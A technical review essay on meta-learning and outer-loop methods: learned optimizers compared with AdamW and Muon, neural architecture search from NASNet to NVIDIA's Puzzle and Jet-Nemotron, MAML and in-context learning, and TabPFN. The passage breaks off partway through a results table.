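An optimizer published in October 2026 gives the outer loop a different kind of choice. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* describes a network that decides how much weight to give to gradients from different periods of the run. It stores the latest gradient together with averages over progressively longer stretches of earlier steps. For each group of up to 256 weights, it chooses a coefficient $\alpha_h$ for each stored average $S_h$ and updates the weights by

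$$\Delta w = -\sum_h \alpha_h S_h$$

All the coefficients are positive, so every update is a blend of the directions given by past gradients. Adam also uses averages of past gradients, but with fixed decay rates.

Meta-training took 0.87 GPU-hours on four networks with at most 8,450 weights each. The developers then tested the optimizer without tuning on 12 small tasks, where it did 5.3% better on average than Adam at default settings. VeLO did 4.5% better and µLO 0.4% better. Celo2 did 6.0% worse, but it ran without the per-task step-size tuning its design requires. The best of the tuned hand-designed optimizers, gradient descent with momentum, did 3.7% better and would probably have improved further with a decaying step size.

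These results suggest that a learned optimizer that takes little compute to meta-train can reduce the tuning needed for small models. For the vision task, the search for good AdamW settings took 7.5 GPU-hours, more than eight times as long as the learned optimizer's meta-training. The evidence on larger models is weak. On a language model with 109.5 million weights, the learned optimizer and Adam both ended with a loss of 7.41. A model of the same type with only 4.4 million weights had reached 3.46, so neither optimizer seems to have trained the larger model properly.

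In *Reactive Optimizers*, also from October 2026, Bai, Liang and colleagues have a language model rewrite the optimizer's code during the run instead of using meta-training.

### How much of the gain is learned

Muon, which has no learned components, also beats AdamW, so Celo2's win over AdamW does not show that meta-training helped. Moudgil and colleagues tested whether it helped more directly, on a language model with 124 million weights. They used a version of Celo2 that differed from Muon only in orthogonalizing the learned network's output instead of an average of recent gradients. The final validation loss was 3.35588 for Celo2 and 3.35636 for Muon.

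A difference of 0.0005 is negligible. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) disregarded improvements of less than 0.003 when they tuned optimizers on models of similar size in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. The standard version of Celo2 finished at a loss of 3.36785. It lacks the constant of 0.2 that multiplies the update in the other version. Adding this hand-chosen constant therefore changed the loss about 25 times as much as replacing Muon's average with a learned network.

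Meta-training can still produce a poor optimizer. Moudgil and colleagues varied a version of Celo2 without orthogonalization, which reached a validation loss of 3.81 on a language model with 30 million weights. The loss was 3.96 without the step that normalizes the update's size, and 4.13 with four units per layer instead of eight. Randomly rescaling the inner models' weights during meta-training makes a few tasks behave like many, and the loss rose to 4.42 without it. The best version only matched Muon.

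The comparisons also let the researchers choose the network's size and other settings using results on a language model, even though meta-training used only images. Some of Celo2's transfer to language models may therefore come from the researchers' choices.

ELO provides better evidence of a learned gain. Its version of Celo2 shares Muon's orthogonalization and began by imitating Muon, yet it did better than Muon on the two smaller language models. Some of what it learned after the imitation phase must have been useful at those sizes. The October optimizer was tested on a vision transformer with equal coefficients in place of its learned ones. All three of those runs diverged, while all three runs with the learned coefficients finished. This shows only that the design needs its learned coefficients, and the optimizer was not compared with Muon.

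### Whether optimizer gains shrink with scale

A learned optimizer that only matches Muon could still be valuable if Muon saved a lot of compute. Researchers have published claims that several new optimizers are about twice as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the comparisons behind these claims used a poorly tuned AdamW. They found that changing only the step size in a widely copied recipe from GPT-3 made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights.

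They then compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on language models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights, tuning each optimizer separately. They measured speedup by the amount of data needed to reach the same loss. If AdamW needs 14 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and another optimizer needs 10 billion, the other optimizer's speedup is 1.4. If their steps take equally long, this is also the compute multiplier for a given model, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed for the same result.

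No rival achieved a speedup over AdamW greater than 1.4 times, and only the smallest models reached that figure. At 1.2 billion weights, the best speedup was about 1.1 times. Muon and similar methods can add up to 10% to the time per step, which could cancel much of that gain. The 1.2-billion-weight models trained with Muon also did no better on ten standard benchmarks, averaging 66.98% against AdamW's 67.15%. Lion, a rival whose formula came from an automated search over programs in 2023, performed about as well as AdamW and fell further behind as models grew.

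Wen and colleagues predict from 16 training runs that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights. There are two reasons to doubt this long extrapolation. First, they assume about 20 tokens per weight, but many developers train on much more data, and the researchers found that speedups from Muon-like methods grow with the amount of data. Second, they chose the settings for the largest models using formulas fitted to smaller ones. They checked those formulas with a full search at 1.2 billion weights for AdamW, but report no such check for Muon. A badly predicted step size could explain part of why Muon loses its advantage, much as fixed step sizes made unscaled learned optimizers fail on wide models.

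Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, chose a variant of Muon for Kimi K2, its 2025 model with about a trillion weights. A company is unlikely to risk such an expensive run on an optimizer that it expects to do worse than AdamW. But we can't tell from the choice how much compute Muon saved, and Moonshot may have valued other properties. Muon was still ahead of AdamW in ELO's test at 1.3 billion weights, as Wen and colleagues also found at about that size. There is therefore reasonably good evidence that the advantage shrinks up to 1.2 billion weights, but not that it disappears in larger models.

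### Running costs and adoption

Learned optimizers also take more time and memory to run. Janson and colleagues rewrote VeLO and the network behind µLO to run efficiently on GPUs. On a model with 355 million weights and small batches, computing the gradients took about 590 milliseconds. Adam's update added 20 milliseconds and VeLO's added 284, so the whole training step was about 43% longer with VeLO. The overhead is smaller when several GPUs share the work. With four GPUs and a smaller model, each step took 13% longer with VeLO than with Adam, 9% longer with µLO's network and 2% longer with Muon. Celo2 stores about five numbers per weight, counting the weight itself, compared with Adam's three. For a model with a trillion weights at four bytes per number, the difference is about 8 terabytes.

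The researchers who build these optimizers say that few people use them. Moudgil and colleagues write that practical adoption is limited, and *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* describes hand-designed optimizers as still dominant in practice. None of them cites a frontier run that used a learned optimizer, though they would have good reason to. A company could be using one in secret. But in 2025 Wen and colleagues named one notable exception to AdamW's dominance, Kimi K2, and it was trained with a hand-designed optimizer.

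## Neural architecture search

An outer loop can also search for a better network instead of a better update rule. A model's architecture consists of how many layers it has, what calculation each layer performs and how the layers connect. Training changes the weights but not the architecture, so someone has to choose the architecture beforehand. Neural architecture search automates that choice. People define a space of possible designs. A program then proposes a design, trains a network built to it, scores the network on data it was not trained on, and uses the score to make better proposals. The proposals can come from a random-number generator, an evolving population, a neural network or, in recent systems such as ASI-Arch, a language model.

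In the two-level objective, $\theta$ now describes the architecture, and the inner loop is ordinary gradient descent. The outer loop needs only the final score of each run, so exploding gradients are not a problem. But the early searches trained thousands of networks from scratch to get those scores.

### From thousands of GPU-days to a handful

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used a small LSTM as the proposer. It described each network as a sequence of choices, such as the size and number of the filters that a layer passes over a picture. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny colour pictures in ten classes. Each proposed network trained on 45,000 of the pictures, and its accuracy on 5,000 others determined a reward $R$. The LSTM's own weights $\theta$ then moved in the direction

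$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_{\theta}\log P(a_t\mid a_{1:t-1};\theta)\,(R_k-b)$$

Here $a_t$ is the $t$-th choice in a design, $T$ is the number of choices, $m$ is the number of networks in a batch, and $b$ is a running average of earlier scores. The update makes a choice more likely if the networks that included it scored above $b$.

Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. The best design had an error rate of 4.47%, which fell to 3.65% when they added 40 filters to every layer by hand. A similar hand-designed network had reached 3.74%, and a newer version of it 3.46%, so the search roughly matched human designers. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) says the search took two weeks, while *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan et al., 2017) says 28 days. The search therefore used between 11,200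 and 22,400 GPU-days, or at least 30 years on a single GPU.

Zoph and colleagues cut this to 2,000 GPU-days by searching for a cell, a small block of layers, and stacking many copies of it. To build a cell, the program repeatedly chose two earlier outputs, one of 13 operations to apply to each, and a way of combining the results. The operations were all common in hand-designed networks, and people still decided how many cells to stack. Because a cell works on images of any size, the researchers could run the search on CIFAR-10 and then train the best design on ImageNet.

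The design transferred well to ImageNet, where the largest network, NASNet, classified 82.7% of images correctly, 1.2 percentage points more than the best published hand-designed network. An unpublished hand-designed network matched this accuracy but needed 42.3 billion multiply-add operations per image, to NASNet's 23.8 billion.

AmoebaNet (2018) came from an evolutionary search that kept a population of designs, copied a good one with a small random change, and discarded the oldest. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) lists the search as taking 3,150 GPU-days. AmoebaNet performed about as well as NASNet.

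Nearly all of this compute went into training networks that the program scored once and threw away. Weight-sharing methods avoid most of this waste by training one large network that contains every candidate design as a part. Candidates with the same operation in the same place share its weights, so the program can score each candidate by running its part of the large network, without training it separately. ENAS (2018) combined weight sharing with an LSTM that proposed candidates. DARTS (2018) replaced each choice of operation with an adjustable mixture, tuned the mixture by gradient descent, and kept the strongest operation at the end. The published DARTS search took 5 GPU-days, 400 times less than NASNet's. However, weight sharing makes the scores less reliable, because weights shared by thousands of designs may not suit any one of them.

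### How close random choices came

These results did not show how much the proposer had contributed. Zoph and colleagues did compare their reinforcement learning proposer with random search in the same space. Its best network was more than one percentage point better after a short training run, but they noted that random search did reasonably well because the space was well constructed.

*Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) recommends two baselines. Random sampling takes one design at random from the search space and uses it, so its average result measures the quality of the space. Random search scores many random designs and keeps the best, so it measures what scoring can achieve without a clever method for choosing which designs to try.

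Li and Talwalkar tried two kinds of random search in the space that DARTS had used. The first, which used early stopping, trained each random design for one pass through the data, trained the best quarter four times longer, and repeated this until the remaining designs had trained for up to 300 passes. It tried more than 700 designs in 9 GPU-days. The second, which used weight sharing, trained one set of weights using a series of random designs, then used those weights to score thousands of random designs. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, with NASNet and AmoebaNet for comparison.

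| Method | Search cost (GPU-days) | Error (%) | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet | 2,000 | 2.65 | 3.3 |
| AmoebaNet | 3,150 | 2.55 | 2.8 |
| ENAS | 6 | 2.91 | 4.2 |
| DARTS, rerun | 10 | 2.78 | 3.3 |
| Random search, early stopping | 9 | 3.03 | 2.2 |
| Random search, weight sharing | 9.7 | 2.85 | 4.3 |

DARTS beat random search with weight sharing by only 0.07 percentage points, which is less than the variation between repeated trainings of the same design. The true gap is probably a little larger, because the random search averaged 2.92% error over six runs after Li and Talwalkar repeated it five times. They reran DARTS only once, so these figures don't measure how much its results vary.

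Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, used the even simpler baseline of random sampling. They took eight search methods and five picture datasets. For each pairing, they ran the search eight times, drew eight random designs from the same space, and trained all 16 networks with the same recipe. They then calculated

$$RI = 100 \times \frac{\text{Acc}_m - \text{Acc}_r}{\text{Acc}_r}$$

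where $\text{Acc}_m$ is the average accuracy of the searched designs and $\text{Acc}_r$ that of the random ones. On CIFAR-10 the improvement ranged from −0.48% to 0.74%. Across all 40 pairings, the searched designs did *worse* than the random ones in 13. Only one method, PDARTS, came out ahead on all five datasets.

The search spaces explain much of this. Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random designs from the DARTS space, and every one had an accuracy between 96.18% and 97.56%. When they replaced the available operations with a deliberately poor set, average accuracy fell by only 0.18 percentage points. People had built so much good design into the space that even a perfect search could have gained little.

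The training recipe affected accuracy more than architecture search did. Yang and colleagues trained random designs with recipes ranging from plain to elaborate, and the most elaborate raised accuracy by over three points, while the largest gain from any search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. NASNet's results show the same pattern. Cutout, which blanks out a square in each training picture, reduced a small NASNet's error from 3.41% to 2.65%. A hand-designed network of about the same size had an error of 3.55% without cutout, so cutout helped about five times as much as the searched design did.

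Zoph and Le also searched for a replacement for the LSTM, using Penn Treebank, a small collection of text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. Their new design reached 64.0 with 25 million weights, better than earlier LSTMs. But in Li and Talwalkar's comparison, an ordinary LSTM with 24 million weights and a better training recipe reached 57.3.

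Neither test covers every kind of search. Yang and colleagues included only methods that took less than four GPU-days, and most of those relied on weight sharing, which scores candidates unreliably. The more compute-intensive searches, which trained each candidate properly, may have made better use of their search spaces. Still, the original papers credited the search with gains that came largely from the search space and training recipe people had chosen.

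### What lasted

EfficientNet (2019), from Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le at Google, became one of the most widely used products of architecture search. They used a search to find a small image classifier, then enlarged it with a hand-designed rule that increases depth, width and image size together. The largest version reached 84.3% accuracy on ImageNet and was 8.4 times smaller than the best earlier convolutional network.

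David So and colleagues, also at Google, tried the same approach on language. Their Evolved Transformer (2019) came from an evolutionary search that began with the Transformer, the hand-designed architecture behind most language models. It matched a large Transformer's translation quality with 37.6% fewer weights. Google used it in its 2020 chatbot, Meena, but returned to a more conventional Transformer for Meena's successor, LaMDA.

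In the Primer paper (2021), So and colleagues searched over the basic operations in a language model's program. Two simple changes accounted for most of the gain: squaring the output of the ReLU activation function, and adding a small convolution, which mixes information from neighbouring tokens, to the attention layers. At 1.9 billion weights, Primer needed a third of the training compute to match a standard Transformer. This compute multiplier of 3 is much larger than the 1.1 to 1.4 that Wen and colleagues found for new optimizers, but the baseline was the standard Transformer, which people had already improved on by hand. NVIDIA used the squared activation in its 340-billion-weight Nemotron-4 model in 2024, but Primer as a whole did not replace the Transformer.

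Searching among full-sized language models would take far too much compute. Training 12,800 candidates with as much compute as GPT-3 used for each would take about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times as much as Grok 4's training run. In *Jet-Nemotron*, Gu, Hu and colleagues (2025) write that researchers have rarely applied architecture search to large language models because training them is so expensive. Their method avoids most of that cost by starting from a model that someone else has already trained.

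### Searching inside a trained model

Architecture search is now mainly a way to make trained language models run faster. NVIDIA's Puzzle (Bercovich, Ronen et al., 2024) was an early large-scale example. Each layer of a Transformer has an attention part, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Puzzle searches for layers where either part could be replaced by a faster one that works almost as well.

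For Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, Bercovich and colleagues allowed six versions of each layer's attention part and nine of its feed-forward part. Some versions were smaller, and others skipped the part altogether. This gave 54 combinations per layer and about 10¹³⁸ possible models, but the program did not have to train any of them from scratch.

Puzzle trained each replacement part separately. Each part received the original model's internal signals as input and learned to reproduce the output of the part it replaced, which took about a billion tokens of text. Because Puzzle trained the attention and feed-forward versions independently, it needed at most 15 small training jobs per layer instead of 54.

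To score a part, Puzzle inserted it into the original model, left everything else unchanged, and measured how far the model's predictions moved. If $s_{ij}$ is the change that version $j$ causes in layer $i$, and $x_{ij}$ is 1 for the chosen version and 0 for the others, the search problem is

$$\min_{x}\;\sum_{i}\sum_{j} s_{ij}\,x_{ij} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j x_{ij}=1 \;\text{ for every layer } i$$

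with further limits on memory and speed, which Bercovich and colleagues measured on the actual hardware. A standard solver finds good answers in seconds. Adding up the scores assumes that the damage from one replacement doesn't depend much on the others. That isn't quite true, so the assembled model then trained on another 45 billion tokens to match the original's predictions. Llama's own training had used more than 15 trillion tokens, over 300 times as many.

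The result, Nemotron-51B, kept 98.4% of the original's benchmark accuracy and generated 1.76 to 2.17 times as many tokens per second on each GPU, depending on input and output lengths.

Puzzle's search clearly did better than chance. Bercovich and colleagues assembled a model at random from the same trained parts, under the same speed limit, and trained both it and Nemotron-51B on 10 billion more tokens. On an average of two benchmarks, the random model scored 74.0 and Nemotron-51B scored 84.3, close to the original model's 85.5. A simpler search that handled layers one at a time also did much worse than Puzzle. The results probably differ from those of the DARTS experiments because the search spaces differ. Some of Puzzle's options do serious damage in the wrong layer, so the search has many bad designs to avoid.

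### Speed-ups and successors

For Jet-Nemotron, also from NVIDIA, the search focused on attention. In full attention, the model stores data about every earlier token in a cache, which grows with the text and slows generation. Linear attention keeps a fixed-size summary instead, but it usually makes the model less accurate. Gu and colleagues searched for the few layers in which full attention was worth keeping.

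Gu and colleagues added a linear alternative to each attention layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, and kept the feed-forward weights frozen. During training, their search program switched randomly between the two kinds of attention so that it could later score many combinations without retraining. The final model kept full attention in two layers and used attention over a limited window in two more. The researchers did much of the remaining design work themselves. They compared existing types of linear attention, invented a new one based on the best, and used a small search to set its dimensions.

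The Jet-Nemotron paper reports that its 2-billion-weight model generates text 47 times as fast as Qwen3-1.7B when the context is 64,000 tokens long, and up to 53.6 times as fast at 256,000. However, the model was built from Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose cache is a quarter the size of Qwen3-1.7B's. Compared with Qwen2.5-1.5B, it is about 12 times as fast at 64,000 tokens, generating 2,885 tokens per second instead of 241. Its cache is smaller by a similar factor, at 154 megabytes instead of 1,792.

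The search also took a fair amount of compute: *DASH* (2026) puts the search stages of Jet-Nemotron at 200 billion tokens. DASH freezes the model's weights during its own search and adjusts only the choice of attention for each layer, which takes minutes on one GPU. *Super Apriel* (2026) also builds on Jet-Nemotron's approach, but it fits a formula that predicts the quality of any combination of layers, then optimizes that formula exactly.

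*Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues, 2026) applied Puzzle to a newer model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B. In a mixture-of-experts model like this one, each feed-forward layer contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and only a few of them process any given token. The search removed a quarter of the experts and limited 8 of the 18 full-attention layers to a window of 8,192 tokens. On a machine with eight GPUs, the resulting model generated tokens 1.22 times as fast as the original for short texts and 1.63 times as fast for long ones.

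Tokens per second can be misleading for models that reason at length before answering, because a faster model may also write more. When Bercovich and colleagues counted completed requests instead, the speedup was at most 1.29 times. The new model was at least as accurate as the original on average, but it had also received extra training by reinforcement learning.

Neural architecture search was still in use in October 2026. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes how NVIDIA cut a model from 120 billion weights to 74 billion by searching for an architecture while compressing the model.

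### Running cost and learning ability

Reusing trained weights makes architecture search practical, but it also changes which designs the search favors. Puzzle selects for designs that closely imitate the original model and run fast. A design that would learn more from the same data has no advantage, because the original model has already done most of the learning.

Jet-Nemotron is more accurate than its parent, Qwen2.5-1.5B, but its architecture may not be the reason. It scored 39.0% on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, compared with 28.9% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. However, it had trained on 400 billion more tokens, including high-quality mathematics and code, which could account for the whole improvement. Testing whether its architecture learns better would require training both designs from scratch on the same data with equal compute.

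Gu and colleagues accept that their designs may not be the best for training from scratch. They argue that the search is still a useful filter, because a design that fails inside a trained model is unlikely to succeed in a full training run. Their argument is plausible for a new type of attention, which can replace the old type without disturbing the rest of the network. It is less convincing for a design whose advantage depends on training all the weights together, and a large improvement in learning might well depend on that too.

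Primer is better evidence that search can find improved learners, because So and colleagues trained their models from scratch and measured the compute that training required. Its roughly threefold gain is the largest in this line of work on language models, and most of it came from two changes that a person could write in a few lines of code.

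## Few-shot meta-learning, from MAML to language models and TabPFN

An outer loop can also keep the update rule and architecture fixed and choose the starting weights. Researchers have mostly used this for few-shot learning, in which a model must learn a task from a handful of examples. In a 5-way 1-shot test, the model gets one labelled picture from each of five unfamiliar classes and must sort new pictures among them, where random guessing would score 20%. An inner run on five pictures takes very little compute, so the outer loop can score a great many runs.

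### MAML

The most influential method of this kind is MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced. The outer loop draws a batch of tasks. For each task $\mathcal{T}_i$, the inner loop starts from the shared weights $\theta$ and takes one or a few steps of ordinary gradient descent on that task's examples:

$$\theta'_i = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta L_{\mathcal{T}_i}(f_\theta)$$

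The outer loop then tests each set of adapted weights on other examples from the same task, and moves the starting point to lower the total loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\,\nabla_\theta \sum_i L_{\mathcal{T}_i}(f_{\theta'_i})$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the inner and outer step sizes. The second formula computes the loss at the adapted weights $\theta'_i$ but updates the starting weights $\theta$. Weights that do badly on every task can therefore still be a good starting point, if a single inner step on each task leads to weights that do well on it.

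With one inner step, the chain rule gives the outer gradient for a task as

$$(I-\alpha H)\,\nabla_{\theta'} L_{\mathcal{T}_i}(f_{\theta'_i})$$

where $H$ is again the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The factor $I-\alpha H$ is the one that makes long unrolls unstable, and MAML avoids the problem by keeping the inner run short, typically five steps.

MAML adds no new parameters and works with any model trained by gradient descent. Finn and colleagues applied it to image classification, curve fitting and reinforcement learning, and it set new records on two few-shot image benchmarks.

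### How little the inner loop contributed

MAML may work because the outer loop finds weights that change quickly and usefully on each new task, or because it finds features that suit all the tasks and hardly need to change. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu, Raghu and colleagues, 2019) tested these explanations by switching off parts of the inner loop.

They treated the last layer (the head) separately from the rest of the network (the body). The head has to change because the same output might stand for dogs in one task and aeroplanes in the next. The table gives their accuracy, in percent, on 5-way tests from miniImageNet, a small set of photographs taken from ImageNet.

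| Version | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 46.9 | 63.1 |
| MAML, body frozen on new tasks | 46.3 | 61.0 |
| ANIL | 46.7 | 61.5 |
| NIL | 48.0 | 62.2 |

ANIL, short for "almost no inner loop", lets the inner loop change only the head, both during meta-training and on new tasks. NIL ("no inner loop") discards the head after meta-training and labels a new picture by comparing its features with those of the labelled examples, without changing any weights. Neither simplification lowered accuracy by more than two percentage points. ANIL also did at least as well as MAML on three reinforcement learning tasks, and its training iterations ran 1.7 times as fast on average.

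The outer loop had mainly learned good features, as ordinary training also does. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, therefore dropped meta-training. They merged all the training tasks into one large classification problem, trained a network on it, and froze its weights. For each new task, they fitted only a linear classifier to the network's features.

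On miniImageNet, the ordinary features scored 62.0% with one example per class and 79.6% with five. MetaOptNet, the best earlier meta-learning method with the same network, scored 62.6% and 78.6%. On a larger benchmark, tieredImageNet, the ordinary features scored 3.8 and 2.9 points higher than MetaOptNet. Training a second network to imitate the first raised the miniImageNet scores to 64.8% and 82.1%. MAML scored about 15 points lower than the first network, but its own network was much smaller, so the gap is weak evidence about the method.

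The evidence is mixed. When Raghu and colleagues trained their network as an ordinary classifier, its features scored only 39.7% on the 1-shot test, compared with 48.4% after MAML. They compared features directly instead of fitting a classifier to them, and their network had only four convolutional layers. Either difference could explain the lower score, and neither paper separates their effects.

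Both papers also tested mainly on new classes that resembled the training classes. *Meta-ticket* (2022) points out that BOIL, a variant of MAML that adapts the body and freezes the head, beats both MAML and ANIL when the new images come from a different domain. Fast changes to the features may therefore help more on unfamiliar tasks. Few-shot benchmarks mostly did not test the ability to learn such tasks, which a general-purpose learner would need.

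### GPT-3 and in-context learning

GPT-3 could learn from a few examples without an outer loop designed for that purpose. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes the model, a network with 175 billion weights trained to predict the next token of text. When a user gave it a few worked examples followed by a new case, it often continued with the right answer, with no change to its weights. Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning.

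On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one worked example and 71.2% with as many examples as would fit in its input. The last score matched or beat those of comparable systems given extra training for the task. The benefit of examples generally grew with model size. GPT-3 still did poorly on some tests, such as a difficult one on whether one sentence follows from another.

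Brown and colleagues described their method as meta-learning, with the training run as the outer loop and in-context learning as the inner loop. The loss on a document shows why the description fits:

$$-\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Each term measures the error in predicting one token, $x_t$, from everything before it. Many documents repeat a small task, such as a column of sums or a list of words with their translations. A model that works out the pattern from the first few items will predict the later ones better, which lowers its total loss. Gradient descent on this loss therefore favours weights that let the model learn from the text it is processing, even though nobody divided the text into tasks.

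Brown and colleagues deliberately took no position on whether GPT-3 learns new tasks this way or just recognizes familiar ones. The TriviaQA scores look more like recognition. A worked example about one fact rarely contains the answer to a question about another, so the examples probably helped by showing what kind of answer to give.

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that the model does something closer to learning, with its attention layers turning the examples into the equivalent of gradients and applying them to the model for that input only. They found that in-context learning behaves like explicit fine-tuning in several respects. This is some evidence for their account, but two different mechanisms could produce similar behaviour.

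### Did single-run training defeat two-level training or absorb it?

GPT-3 can be read as evidence for or against two-level training. The case against is that ordinary training produced a far more general few-shot learner than the explicit outer loops researchers had spent years building. GPT-3 came from a single large run with a hand-designed objective and optimizer, and nobody had to assemble a collection of tasks or differentiate through an inner training run. Tian and colleagues' result fits this reading well, because there too ordinary training did what the outer loop was supposed to do.

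One can also describe the large run as two-level training. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) describes how a separate learning algorithm can arise in a network's activations, with a different speed and different biases from the gradient descent that trained the weights. Here gradient descent corresponds to evolution, and the learner that operates within the input corresponds to the brain. Usage of the labels is loose, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which calls in-context learning a static form of meta-learning, labels the two loops the opposite way from Brown and colleagues.

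The two accounts agree on what happened, and which is more useful depends on the forecast. GPT-3 is evidence against the idea that developers will gain by spending compute on an explicit outer loop, but it is evidence that an outer process can produce a fast learner nobody designed. The second point needs two qualifications. First, Brown and colleagues found that in-context learning improved relatively smoothly as models grew, so this inner learner did not arrive in a single jump. Second, because the weights don't change, the model loses whatever it learned from one input when it starts on another. GPT-3's input held only 2,048 tokens. Newer models accept far longer inputs, but these are still small compared with the data in a training run.

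### From memorizing tasks to learning new ones

*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) studied how a network acquires an inner learning algorithm in a small, controlled setting. The researchers made each task from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by multiplying every image by the same random matrix and shuffling which label went with which digit. Both the matrix and the shuffle changed from task to task. A transformer processed a sequence of these images and labels, and had to predict each image's label before seeing it. The outer loop was ordinary training with Adam.

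The number of tasks determined what the transformer learned:

- With few tasks, it memorized them all. Its accuracy was high from the first picture in a sequence and did not improve.
- With more tasks, it used the first pictures to identify which known task it faced. Accuracy rose during the sequence, but only on tasks from meta-training.
- With at least 2¹³ = 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, accuracy also rose on scramblings that were not in meta-training. It rose even on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, although the transformer had trained only on digits.

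The last group had acquired something like a general learning algorithm, though a modest one. The table compares its percent accuracy after 99 examples with that of other methods. Guessing would score about 10%.

| Method | Digits | Clothing | Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 70.3 | 50.8 | 14.8 |
| MAML | 53.7 | 48.4 | 17.4 |
| LSTM | 25.4 | 28.1 | 12.1 |
| Transformer | 73.7 | 62.2 | 19.4 |
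| VSML | 79.0 | 68.5 | 24.1 |

The gradient descent baseline is weak because it made one update per example, whereas normal training goes over the same examples many times. VSML, which did best, is an in-context learner with more hand-designed structure. The LSTM did badly because it has to compress everything it has learned into a small memory, while a transformer keeps information about every earlier example. Kirsch and colleagues found that, across architectures, memory size predicted performance much better than the number of weights.

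The change from memorizing to learning could be abrupt during training as well. In one experiment the loss barely moved for about 35,000 steps and then fell sharply. This plateau was longer with more tasks and shorter with larger batches. It disappeared when part of each batch used a single fixed order of labels, which gave the network something easy to memorize first. Kirsch and colleagues suspect that language and other natural data contain many such easy subtasks. That would help explain why in-context learning improved more smoothly in language models than in the scrambled-digit experiments.

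The threshold of 8,192 tasks is specific to this set-up, because all the tasks came from one dataset and differed only in their scrambling. Celo2, by contrast, needed only four meta-training tasks. It receives gradients that a standard algorithm has already computed, so most of its learning procedure was built in from the start. A network that must learn the whole procedure needs thousands of tasks even for scrambled digits. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) applies the same idea to a collection of small real datasets, but collecting thousands of those is hard.

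### TabPFN: learning from synthetic tables

The clearest success of deliberate two-level training came in prediction on tabular data, where researchers could generate as many tasks as they wanted. Much of the data in business and science is in tables, where each row might be a patient and each column a measurement. The task is to predict one column from the others. For about 20 years the best tools were gradient-boosted decision trees, which add together the predictions of many small sets of yes-or-no rules. They learn each table from scratch, and tuning them for the best results can take hours.

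TabPFN replaces this with a transformer already trained to learn from tables. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) presents its second version. The outer loop used only artificial tables, which a program generated as follows.

1. The program picks the table's size and difficulty at random and draws a random network of causes and effects.
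2. It gives every link in the network a random function, such as a small neural network, a decision tree or a rule that sorts numbers into categories.
3. For each row, it feeds random noise in at the top of the network and lets the values flow through.
4. It chooses some points in the network as the visible columns and one as the target. It may then distort values or delete some, to imitate the flaws of real data.

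The transformer receives the whole table with the target hidden in some rows and has to predict the hidden values. Training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log q_\theta\big(y_{\text{test}}\mid X_{\text{test}},D_{\text{train}}\big)\right]$$

where $D_{\text{train}}$ is the rows with a visible target, $X_{\text{test}}$ is the visible part of the other rows, and $q_\theta$ is the probability that the transformer gives to the hidden values $y_{\text{test}}$. The average is over generated tables. The lowest possible loss comes from Bayesian prediction, which considers every process that the generator could have used and weights each by how likely it is given the visible rows. Nobody could compute this exactly for such a varied generator, but the transformer learns to approximate it.

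TabPFN then handles a real table just as it handles an artificial one. The user supplies the labelled rows and the rows to predict, and the transformer learns and predicts in a single pass with fixed weights. By default, TabPFN averages four or eight passes over slightly different versions of the table.

TabPFN's meta-training took two million steps of 64 tables each, or about 130 million tables in total. Each table had at most 2,048 training rows and fewer than 75,000 cells. The run lasted two weeks on eight consumer GPUs, roughly a thousandth of VeLO's chip time. At their full half-precision speed of about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each, those GPUs could have performed at most about 10²¹ FLOP, one three-hundredth of GPT-3's training compute. These figures exclude the trial runs that Hollmann and colleagues used to choose the generator's settings.

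### The *Nature* results

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets, 29 for classification and 28 for regression. Each had at most 10,000 rows and 500 columns, and the classification datasets had at most 10 classes. The strongest single competing method was CatBoost, a version of boosted trees. The researchers limited tuning to four hours.

| | TabPFN | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Categories, default settings | 0.939 | 0.752 |
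| Categories, tuned | 0.952 | 0.822 |
| Numbers, default settings | 0.923 | 0.872 |
| Numbers, tuned | 0.968 | 0.875 |

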